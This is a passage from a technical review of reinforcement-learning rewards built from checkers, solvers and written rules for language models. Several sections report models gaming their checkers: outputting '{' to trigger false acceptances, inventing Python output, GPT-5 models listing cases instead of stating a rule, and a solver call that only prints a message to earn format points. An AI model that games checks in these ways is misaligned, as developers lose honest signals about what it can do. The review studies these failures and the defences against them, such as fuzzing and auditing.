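*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for how far noisy rewards separate the advantages of correct and wrong answers. The average gap is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and J is 1 minus the share of correct answers the checker rejects, minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, the gap is 1 / 0.433 ≈ 2.31 with the perfect checker, 0.5 / 0.331 ≈ 1.51 with the strict one, and 0.833 / 0.484 ≈ 1.72 with the lenient one.

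The lenient checker scores better than the strict one on this measure, but the measure describes only a single update and assumes that errors are random. These errors are systematic, so the model can learn to avoid or trigger them. Under the strict checker, the model learns to write π/4 instead of the equally correct 45°, and the checker then stops making errors. Under the lenient checker, the model can learn to write "{" instead of solving the problem. The error then becomes more common until every answer in the group is "{", every reward is 1, and GRPO has no learning signal.

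The difference is greatest on hard problems. If only one of eight answers is correct and the strict checker rejects it, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. If none is correct and the lenient checker accepts "{", that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest a pass-or-fail reward can give in a group of eight.

### A theory of imperfect rewards

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze which outputs gain probability under the policy gradient when the training reward differs from the true one. In their simplest case, the raw score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to

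probability of the output × advantage of the output.

If an output's reward is below the current average, its advantage is negative and the model gradually stops producing it. How far below the average the reward is makes little difference, so mistakenly giving an output a low reward usually does no harm unless that output has the highest true reward. In pass-or-fail mathematics, every correct answer has the highest true reward, so wrongly rejecting one does little harm only if the model can easily reach another correct answer that the checker accepts. This is the case when 45° and π/4 are both correct but the checker accepts only one of them.

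False acceptances are harmful when they give a bad output a higher reward than the best one. Even a smaller reward can do harm if it is above average and the bad output starts out more likely than the best one, because the model can then drift toward the bad output and stay there for a long time.

The formula also implies that errors on very unlikely outputs, such as the strange answer "{", hardly matter, because it multiplies the advantage by the output's probability. This guarantee covers only a limited training time, and the longer the training, the smaller the output's starting probability has to be. The theorem therefore does not rule out a trick that appears only after hundreds of iterations.

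Some errors in the reward help training. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, its greater probability outweighs its smaller advantage. The model then learns to produce the mediocre output and may take a very long time to switch to the best one. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the model moves directly to the best one.

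Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving 0.5 points for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas a pass-or-fail reward, given only when the response met both, could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some other experiments, partial credit succeeded where the pass-or-fail reward failed. Developers therefore need to measure how often the starting model satisfies each rule before deciding whether to give partial credit.

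The proofs assume a simplified model, exact gradients, and a single prompt. The experiments suggest that the ideas also apply to language models, but they cannot confirm the theorems for large networks.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how systematic errors affect training by adding them to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew the true score. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a certain formula marker, the model learned more slowly at first. It then stopped using the marker and ended up about as good as a model trained with the perfect checker.

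False acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to the right number, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. In another test, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off below its potential. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of these experiments, final accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

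These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and what other behavior came with it. The checker's initial error rate did not predict them, and training could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers.

Random errors are less dangerous because the model cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 75.85% without the errors. Tolerance varies between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were wrong.

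False rejections still hinder training. *TinyV* (2025) found that correcting them made training faster and more successful. Like the hybrid verifier, it uses a small model to reconsider answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in its audit were correct, and that the method added 2.6 to 2.8 points while lengthening each training step by 6%. They also note that TinyV's rate of false acceptances, which matters most for reward hacking, is unreported.

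### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format. The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

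A random reward should have no effect on average, because each answer is as likely to be pushed up as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can shift a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. After that, random rewards can still lower the token's probability but can no longer raise it. A token at 0.9 would reach the limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks its increases. Clipping therefore favors what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, a habit that tends to go with correct answers. With random rewards, the share of such answers rose from 65% to more than 90%.

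Later studies dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It argues that the Qwen models had probably already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a new benchmark that the models could not have seen.

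The starting scores may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the prompt format used in such tests can reduce the untrained model's accuracy, in which case part of the improvement would come from learning the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported baselines are lower than official or standardized results.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, and that clipping under these rewards mainly makes the model's choices less varied. Gupta and Joshi add that this study also found gains on models outside the Qwen family, and they consider the question open. The newest proposal, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is that random rewards help if the starting model can already produce useful behavior from the prompt. Its experiments trained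 models on random token sequences, and the results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came first.

These findings make the gains from any answer checker harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' rules raised Qwen2.5-7B from 41.0 to 55.0, but almost any reward might have produced some of those 14 points. Their comparisons between verifiers are more reliable, since every run started from the same model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the problem affects most of the field. A run with random rewards would show how much of a gain depends on the checker.

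### When the exact check is the wrong check

Models can game exact programs too, as the padded explanations of access decisions showed. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explained the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule gave each train the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one.

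OpenAI's GPT-5 models and OLMo 3, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, sometimes submitted lists, some of them in the form of a general rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Allowing GPT-5 mini to reason for longer increased the number of lists from 0 to 32 and then to 84, and most appeared on harder problems.

These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker. The second copy's checker renamed all the trains before testing the answer. A real rule still works after renaming, but a list of names does not. The gap between the reward and the model's score on the stricter test kept growing with the original checker and stayed near zero with the stricter one. The study covers one kind of puzzle, and other tasks may not allow such a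 simple correction.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such loopholes before training by fuzzing the checker, which means using a program to feed it many unusual inputs and see whether it accepts any that it shouldn't. Another option is to audit a sample of answers during training. In a language-model experiment, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* found that the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and that a correction based on such audits reversed the trend.

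Learned verifiers are harder to repair. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject the trick answers they had found. This reduced the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that such errors had caused. But a new search found other tricks, which fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

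## Solvers and proof checkers that score each reasoning step

A reward based only on the final answer gives full marks to a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. This is common in logic questions with only two or three possible answers, because a guess is often right. Several researchers therefore score the reasoning itself. The language model writes each step in a formal language, or another program translates it, and a solver or proof checker tests whether the step follows from the premises. A solver searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together, while a proof checker checks each line of a formal proof. Training uses the results as ordinary rewards and does not differentiate them.

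### Compiler errors as token-level rewards

In Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Feedback (RLSF), an early system of this kind, Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024) give different rewards to different parts of an answer. They start from a *certificate*, a symbolic tool's record of what is wrong with an output and where, and turn it into a reward for every token. They stress that the tool doesn't have to be differentiable, unlike the reasoning components in many earlier combinations of logic and neural networks.

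In one task, a model had to turn line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++, and an ordinary compiler checked the result. If the program did not compile, tokens in faulty lines (for example, one with an undeclared variable) received 0 and all other tokens received 1. If it compiled, every token received 1 + r, where r is the share of tests that the program passed. Each token in a program that passed 60% of its tests would therefore receive 1.6.

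The table shows the results for CodeGemma-2b, a small model from Google, on 1,778 programs. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Programs that compile | Tests passed | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of correct programs | 11.3 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Imitation, then 1 or 0 for compiling | 54.9 | 24.7 | 12.8 |
| Imitation, then RLSF | 64.0 | 41.3 | 28.8 |

Jha and colleagues credit the improvement over the pass-or-fail reward to token-level feedback. But their reward also included test results, which the pass-or-fail reward did not. For another model, the pass-or-fail reward raised the share of programs that compiled from 12.0% to 48.4% but left the share of tests passed at about 11%, as expected when test results aren't part of the reward. The experiment doesn't show how much of RLSF's advantage came from locating the errors and how much from running the tests.

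### Steps small enough for a prover to check

A compiler reads C++ directly, so RLSF needed no translation there. Reasoning in English must be translated into logic before it can be checked, and small language models are poor at writing formal proofs. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) presents PRoSFI, a method that gives the model an easier task than writing proofs. The model states what each step concludes and what it depends on, and a prover checks whether the conclusion follows.

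One of their problems has these premises, each given in both English and logic:

- h1: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h3: Hattie has moral courage.
- h4: Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

The model has to decide whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true. It first reasons in English and then writes a structured list of steps. Each step has an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it uses (fewer than five), a conclusion in logic, and the name of the inference rule. The first step, s1, uses h3 and h4 to conclude that Hattie stands up for her principles. The second uses h1 and s1 to conclude that the statement is false.

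A program turns each entry into a problem for Lean, a proof assistant, or for an automatic prover or solver such as Prover9 or Z3. To test a step with a solver, the program combines the cited premises with the negation of the conclusion. If no assignment makes all of them true, the conclusion follows. The second step would fail this test if it cited only h1, because h1 alone doesn't establish that Hattie stands up for anything.

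The whole answer then receives one of four rewards:

- 1.0 if the answer is correct and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails
- 0.1 if the format is right but the answer is wrong
- 0 if the program cannot read the output

Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group are correct, but only two have fully verified steps. An answer-only reward gives all eight the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. PRoSFI gives the two verified answers 1.0 and the other six 0.3, so training makes those six less likely. Because GRPO rescales reward differences within each group, the exact value of 0.3 matters only in groups that also contain wrong answers.

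The prover checks every step, but a correct answer with one bad step out of ten gets the same score of 0.3 as one with ten bad steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) instead trains a model that writes proofs directly in Lean. Lean marks the sound steps and the first one that fails, and training uses these marks to assign credit within the proof.

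### Right answers and sound reasoning

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles with short background stories. They tested it on ProverQA's hard problems and on 128 even harder ones, called Extra. Besides an answer-only reward, they tried the PRoSFI reward on a model that had to write complete Lean proofs. An answer counts as sound if it is correct and its reasoning is valid. All figures are percentages.

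| Training | Hard, correct | Hard, judged sound | Extra, correct | Extra, judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly, and 9.0% of its answers were sound. The answer-only reward doubled its accuracy, but most of its correct answers still relied on faulty reasoning. In one case, the model inferred "selfless" from "not self-centered", which the premises did not support.

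The soundness figures come from a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rather than a proof checker. The researchers reviewed its verdicts on ten answers from each of the two main models. They agreed with all ten for the answer-only model but found the judge slightly too strict on PRoSFI, because it rejected two answers for minor faults such as naming the wrong inference rule. The judge therefore does not seem to have favored PRoSFI, though twenty answers are too few to measure its error rate.

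A second uncertainty is whether part of the gain in soundness comes from the format rather than the reward. The prompt told the PRoSFI model, but not the answer-only model, to reason in small steps and cite its premises. None of the three models was trained to write structured steps with a reward for the answer alone. The Lean results suggest that the reward works only with a format the model can manage. With Lean and the same reward scheme, the model earned the full reward on only 13.8% of hard problems, and its proofs often consisted of a single automatic command that had little to do with its English reasoning.

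The method also worked on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Models trained on puzzles with three to seven characters were tested on puzzles with eight. Compared with the answer-only reward, PRoSFI raised judged soundness from 47.9% to 80.9% and accuracy from 94.3% to 97.4%.

An auditor can still use the structured list after training to find the first step that failed and the premises that step cited. A developer can also sample several answers and keep one that passes every check, which raised soundness further in the experiments.

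These experiments compare solver-based rewards with answer-only rewards, not with a learned model that scores steps. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues use Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label errors in formal reasoning tasks, then train a step-scoring model on the labels. Such a model can score steps that nobody has translated into logic, but its scores lack the solver's guarantee of correctness.

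### When two words mean the same thing

Provers match rules to facts by *unification*, which normally requires the expressions to have the same form. If a rule applies to anyone who "purchased" a car and the premise says that Anna "bought" one, the prover treats the two verbs as unrelated and rejects a reasonable step. *Soft unification* also allows a match between different expressions with nearly the same meaning.

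In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2026) use soft unification when translating reasoning into logic for a theorem prover. This is meant to reduce the ambiguity of ordinary language, so that the prover rejects fewer good steps because of their wording. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on data built with the resulting scores beat GPT-4o by 11.6% and o4-mini by 2% on language inference and logical reasoning tasks. They also report that the score remains reliable without reference answers.

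Soft unification avoids some false rejections but risks false acceptances, which do more lasting damage in training. It can safely treat "bought" and "purchased" as equivalent, but if it also matched "not self-centered" with "selfless", it would approve the mistake that the answer-only model made.

### Valid steps that add nothing

A step can pass every logical test and still be useless. Take three premises: every whale is a mammal, every mammal breathes air, and Moby is a whale. A model that has to show that Moby breathes air might write these four lines:

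| Line | Valid? | New? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moby is a whale or is not a whale. | Yes | No, it is true whatever the premises say |
| 2. Moby is a whale. | Yes | No, it repeats a premise |
| 3. Moby is a mammal. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Moby breathes air. | Yes | Yes |

A reward that counts valid steps would give this proof four points, although only two lines contribute to the conclusion. Rewarding the share of valid steps also favors padding. If the model writes lines 3 and 4 and then adds the unsupported claim that Moby lives in the Atlantic, two of its three steps (67%) are valid. Adding ten more lines like the first raises the share to 92%, even though the proof still contains the unsupported claim.

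*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses SPRING, a reward that distinguishes four kinds of step. The paper defines a problem's premises separately from its *domain constraints*, the general rules of the puzzle, such as "each house has exactly one owner".

- A *valid* step follows from the premises and domain constraints together and is consistent with them.
- A *tautological* step follows from the domain constraints alone.
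- A *novel* step is valid but not tautological, is not equivalent to any premise, and does not follow from the earlier accepted steps and the domain constraints.
- A *contradictory* step conflicts with the premises, the domain constraints or the earlier accepted steps.

The novelty test leaves out the premises because every valid step follows from them. If the test included them, no valid step would count as new.

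SPRING rewards correct puzzle answers, readable output, novel steps and agreement between the steps and the final answer, and subtracts points for contradictions. If each signal runs from 0 to 1, a perfect answer earns 1.55. Even with perfect steps, a wrong answer earns at most 0.60, less than any correct answer in the required format.

The definitions still leave loopholes. The solver compares a step with one premise at a time, so a line that just joins two premises with "and" counts as novel. The order of the steps also matters. "Moby is a mammal or a fish" adds nothing after line 3, but if it comes before line 3, both lines count as new deductions. A new deduction can also be irrelevant to the question. This matters less in the logic-grid puzzles that Ali and colleagues used most, because the answer is the complete grid and nearly any new fact helps fill it in.

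Four models were trained with GRPO on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and AR-LSAT, a set of analytical questions from the US law school admission test. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Answer-only" is the better of two models trained without step rewards.

| Model | ZebraLogic, answer-only | ZebraLogic, SPRING without novelty | ZebraLogic, SPRING | AR-LSAT, answer-only | AR-LSAT, SPRING without novelty | AR-LSAT, SPRING |
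|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 | 35.7 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 56.5 | 73.9 |

The full reward beat the answer-only reward in all eight comparisons. Without the novelty term, the reward with solver feedback did worse than the answer-only reward in five of them. The novelty term also shortened the reasoning on solved puzzles, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 22 steps with the full reward and 35 without the novelty term. On the puzzles the model failed, removing the novelty term raised contradictions from 0.5 to 6.8 per hundred steps, even though the reward still penalized them. These results support the novelty term, but they don't directly measure how much models would pad their reasoning under a reward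 for validity alone, because the experiment did not include one.

### Splitting the reward into separate criteria

*Logic-Verified GRPO* gives partial credit for each reasoning step that the Z3 solver verifies, instead of requiring the whole chain to pass. Training with either partial or whole-chain credit raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8 to 10 points on two sets of logic questions. The main advantage of partial credit was better calibration.

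*Rubric as Reward* divides the reward into five criteria. A program can check whether the answer is correct, whether the steps are valid according to Z3, and whether the format is correct. The other two criteria, whether the model used the premises and whether its reasoning was complete, require judgment. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five versions of the reward and tested it on 166 difficult questions.

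The best version used separate, machine-checked criteria and reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 points above the baseline. That gain is eleven questions on this test, so it may be partly due to chance. Separate criteria also did better than a single score combining the same checks.

Models with almost the same accuracy had considerably different scores on the individual criteria. Training tended to improve the machine-checked qualities while the judged ones got worse. The study's term for this is an "optimization tax". A model can learn to write steps that Z3 accepts while leaving out more of the argument, and a developer who tracks only accuracy and validity would not notice.

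### Correct programs that contain no reasoning

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and an engine derives the answer from them. If a model writes its reasoning as a Prolog program, anyone can read the rules and run them. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve school mathematics problems this way.

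With a reward based mainly on correct answers, the model learned to reason in English and use Prolog for little more than the final calculation. In the extreme case, such a program contains only the answer, such as "the solution is 42", which is correct but shows an auditor none of the reasoning.

The third reward was meant to prevent hard-coded answers. It adds points for proper program structure, but multiplies those points by 0.2 if the program simply states a number as its solution. The penalty doesn't reduce the points for correctness, so a program that hard-codes the correct answer still earns points, though fewer than a program that computes it.

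The next table compares this reward with the simplest one under three prompts, with one attempt per problem. A program counts as structured if it defines at least one rule of its own and contains at least one arithmetic constraint. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt | Accuracy, simple reward | Structured, simple reward | Accuracy, structure reward | Structured, structure reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
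| Minimal instructions | 77.9 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 0.3 |
| Numbered steps | 85.3 | 1.1 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| Review before answering | 74.4 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 76.3 |

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between accuracy and auditability. The second row fits this conclusion, since accuracy fell by 21 points. But in the third row, three quarters of the programs became structured while accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the prompt. Under the minimal prompt, the penalty had almost no effect on structure. The third reward also differed from the first in several other ways, including a schedule that shifted weight from format to correctness, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

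The structure test is also easy to satisfy, because a program could pass by defining a rule that plays no part in the answer. A stricter test would check whether deleting the rule changes the answer.

### Rule feedback as text

Feedback can also describe in words which rule the model broke and let it try again, instead of reducing everything the checker found to a numerical reward. In *Rule-Guided Feedback* (Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025), one copy of GPT-4 proposes an answer and another, the teacher, compares it with a list of written rules. The teacher explains any violation without revealing the solution. The first copy can ask questions and revise its answer for up to five turns.

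In a chess task, the model had to find a move that gives immediate checkmate. It first proposed a knight move, and the teacher replied that this was not checkmate and named the rule it violated. The model's third proposal was correct. Accuracy on this task rose from 36.4% with a plain prompt to 62.6%, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative prompting method. Accuracy on writing sonnets that follow a strict form rose from 62.0% to 89.4%.

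Some of this improvement may come from the model having several attempts. On tasks that the teacher could not judge reliably, an external program checked the answer, so the model could learn that its answer was wrong and try another. Diallo and colleagues found that without explicit lists of violations, the teacher's accuracy fell by 8.5% and undetected violations rose by 12%. The model sometimes repeated its old answer despite the correction.

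With text feedback, an edited rule takes effect on the next question, without retraining. But the weights stay unchanged, so the model can repeat the same mistake on later questions, and every correction takes extra computation. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) combines text feedback with rewards. A formal interpreter returns its verdicts while the model is reasoning, and training also rewards the result. The trained models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, outperformed earlier methods by averages of 10.4% and 14.2%, respectively, on six benchmarks.

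### Errors in the translation

A solver's guarantee covers only the formulas it receives. Suppose a club has the rule "Only members may vote", and a model translates this as "if someone is a member, they may vote". The rule means that anyone who may vote is a member. Given that Ann is a member, the model concludes that Ann may vote, and the solver confirms the step. The step follows from the formula but not from the club's rule, which leaves room for members who can't vote, such as those who haven't paid their fees. The solver never receives the English sentence, so it can't detect the error.

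The problem gets worse when the model being trained also writes the translation. A policy gradient reinforces whatever earns a high score, including a mistranslation that makes the deductions easier. Contradictory premises would be the extreme case, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. SPRING guards against this by checking that the translated premises are consistent and give a single answer, but a misread clue can still produce a puzzle that passes both checks. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their solver checks steps only against the model's own translation. Their largest group of failures on ZebraLogic was 84 puzzles with wrong answers that had passed the solver's consistency check.

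PRoSFI avoids part of the problem because its puzzles come with correct formulas for the premises. The model still writes its reasoning twice, in English and as a structured list, and the prover checks only the list. Chen and colleagues note that the list may not cover the whole argument, so they used a separate judge for soundness.

Another approach is to score the translation as well as the logic. *LogicTrack* (2026) gives each step the score

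λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification,

where fidelity measures how well the step stays grounded in the given premises, verification records the solver's verdict, and λ sets their relative weight. The system keeps a step if its score and the running average are high enough, and otherwise goes back and tries another. Because the two parts are added, a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other. With λ at 0.5, a valid step with a fidelity of only 0.2 scores 0.6, while a completely faithful step that the solver refutes scores 0.5. Multiplying the two, as OpenAI's safe completions do with helpfulness and safety, would give 0.2 and 0.

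The most direct test of a translation compares it with a correct one. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) can do this because its training puzzles began as formulas that a language model turned into stories. The model being trained reads the story, writes a formula and calls a solver. Z3 then searches for an assignment that satisfies one formula but not the other. For example, if the original formula says that Alice or Bob attends, and the model writes that exactly one of them does, the formulas differ in the case where both attend. The model receives 1 point if no such assignment exists, 1 point for a correct answer, and 0.1 each for the right format and a working solver call. It loses slightly more than 1 point for a wrong answer, so on yes-or-no questions it scores better on average by admitting ignorance than by guessing.

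With this reward, Qwen3.5-9B answered 97.2% of the test puzzles correctly, and 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent to the originals. When Sun and Meel removed the point for equivalence, accuracy fell to 91.2% and equivalence to 80.6%. Accuracy fell less, which suggests that the model often reached the right answer despite a wrong formula. Some of its solver calls now only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the 0.1 points for a working call.

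This test needs a reference formula, which someone has to write unless the problem is a generated puzzle. That may be practical for an expert with a fixed set of rules. A lawyer and a logician could translate a voting rule once, check it carefully, and give every model the same formula, much as PRoSFI supplies its premises. The model would then translate only the facts of each case. It could still get those wrong, for example by recording Ann as a member when her membership has lapsed, and the solver would accept that error too.

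## Rules in place of a preference reward model, and beside one

A solver can test whether a step follows from its premises, but no program can test which of two answers people will prefer, so developers usually train a reward model on people's choices. Some researchers have tried to replace that model with logical formulas or checklists, while others keep it and add written rules to its score.

### Direct preference optimization

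Most of these studies use direct preference optimization (DPO), either as a rival or as the training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of raising the average learned reward r while penalizing the policy for drifting from a reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

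π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, with the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]).

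Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, so the two logarithms differ by ln 4. With β = 1, the implied chance that people prefer the first answer is 80%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change implies a chance of only 53%, so the model has to move further from the reference to fit the data.

DPO is differentiable with respect to the model's output probabilities because it scores existing answers and needs no sampling, but it contains no written rule. Rafailov and colleagues describe the trained policy as "secretly a reward model", so a comparison with DPO is a comparison with a learned reward, though nobody can inspect that reward separately from the policy.

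*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) translates DPO and its variants into logical formulas, using a generalized form of semantic loss. The formulas describe how the trained and reference models should treat the preferred and rejected answers. Researchers can use them to compare loss functions, but an expert can't learn from them why people preferred an answer.

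### Similarity between logical formulas

*A First-Order Logic–Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (Jiang and Zhu, 2025) presents S-GRPO, a method that rewards an answer for resembling a reference answer in logical form. A translation model turns both answers into first-order logic, which describes objects, their properties and their relations. A program splits the formulas into tokens and compares the tokens' vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Tokens with a similarity above 0.6 count as related. If one token matches several others, the program tries every alignment and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward, between 0 and 1, measures how close the matched formulas are to being logically equivalent.

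S-GRPO also adds a supervised term to the GRPO objective:

log(π(y*) / π_ref(y*)),

where y* is the reference answer. The reference model never changes, so this term has the same gradient as ordinary imitation of y*. It is differentiable with respect to the output probabilities, whereas GRPO uses the logic score as a black box.

Jiang and Zhu trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B on about 30,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained model with the untrained one. The results are percentages.

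| Training | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred answers | 0.95 | 2.41 | 96.62 |
| DPO | 28.69 | 53.95 | 17.35 |
| S-GRPO | 22.82 | 52.09 | 25.09 |

S-GRPO lost slightly more comparisons than it won, so by this test the training did not improve the model. Jiang and Zhu emphasize that S-GRPO did far better than imitation. They explain that the dataset's answers are mostly short, while the untrained model writes long, detailed ones. But this also counts against the logic reward, because if imitating the reference answers makes a model lose 97% of its comparisons, similarity to those answers is a poor target for this judge.

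The average reward during training was only 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The figures would be almost the same if a quarter of the answers scored 0.68 and the rest scored 0, so most answers probably scored at or near 0. Any group in which every answer scored 0 would have given GRPO no training signal.

A good answer can get a low score. Richardson and colleagues quote an example from a safety dataset in which a user asks whether drinking brake fluid will kill them. The rejected answer says only that it will not, while the preferred answer adds a warning about vomiting, fainting and kidney damage. An answer that told the user to call a poison center at once would share almost no predicates with the preferred one, so it could score lower than the rejected answer. The formulas also leave out tone, emphasis and clarity, which often determine what people prefer.

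Translation errors add to the problem. In their own example, Jiang and Zhu translate "All men are mortal" into a formula meaning that everything mortal is a person. They then conclude that an alien is not mortal because it is not a person, which follows from the formula but not from the sentence.

A reader can inspect the two formulas and see which parts matched. But there is no general rule to edit, because each question has its own reference answer as the standard. To make the model more cautious about poisons, someone would have to rewrite the reference answers on that subject.

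S-GRPO did better when the desired output was a formula. In translating English into logic, it scored 87.4 for equivalence, compared with 85.0 for imitation. The preference experiment did not include a separately trained reward model, so it doesn't show whether logic can replace one. DPO is the closest comparison, but it also learned from the rejected answers, which S-GRPO ignored.

### Rules extracted from preferences

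AutoRule (Wang and Xiong, 2025) keeps the learned reward model and adds a rule score to it, as OpenAI did with its hand-written propositions, but a language model writes the rules. Wang and Xiong showed DeepSeek-R1 pairs of answers, told it which one was preferred, and asked it to explain why. They then had it extract general rules from its own reasoning and merge the duplicates. This produced 25 rules from 256 examples in UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labeled preferences.

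Wang and Xiong measured how often each rule agreed with the recorded preference, counting only pairs where the rule favored one answer. Agreement was highest (85.5%) for the rule to check answers against the given context and avoid unsupported claims. It was 76.2% for a rule requiring correct formulas and working code, and 69.9% for one about seeking clarification when a request is ambiguous. The two rules with the lowest agreement (66.6% and 67.4%) both require brevity.

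During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers yes or no for each rule. The total reward is

learned reward + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5,

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each of the 25 rules is therefore worth 0.4 points. The −7.5 has no effect on GRPO, which subtracts the group's average anyway.

The factor of 10 matters because Wang and Xiong sampled only two answers per prompt. With two answers, GRPO gives the better one the same positive advantage regardless of the margin, so the rules matter only when they change which answer scores higher. Suppose the reward model scores answer A 0.5 points above answer B, but B satisfies two more rules. The rules add 0.8 points to B's score, which puts it ahead of A. Without the factor of 10, they would add only 0.08 points, and A would still score higher.

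The next table compares AutoRule with GRPO runs that used the same reward model and starting point. The UltraFeedback column gives the percentage of wins against the starting model. The other columns give the percentage of wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with and without a correction for answer length.

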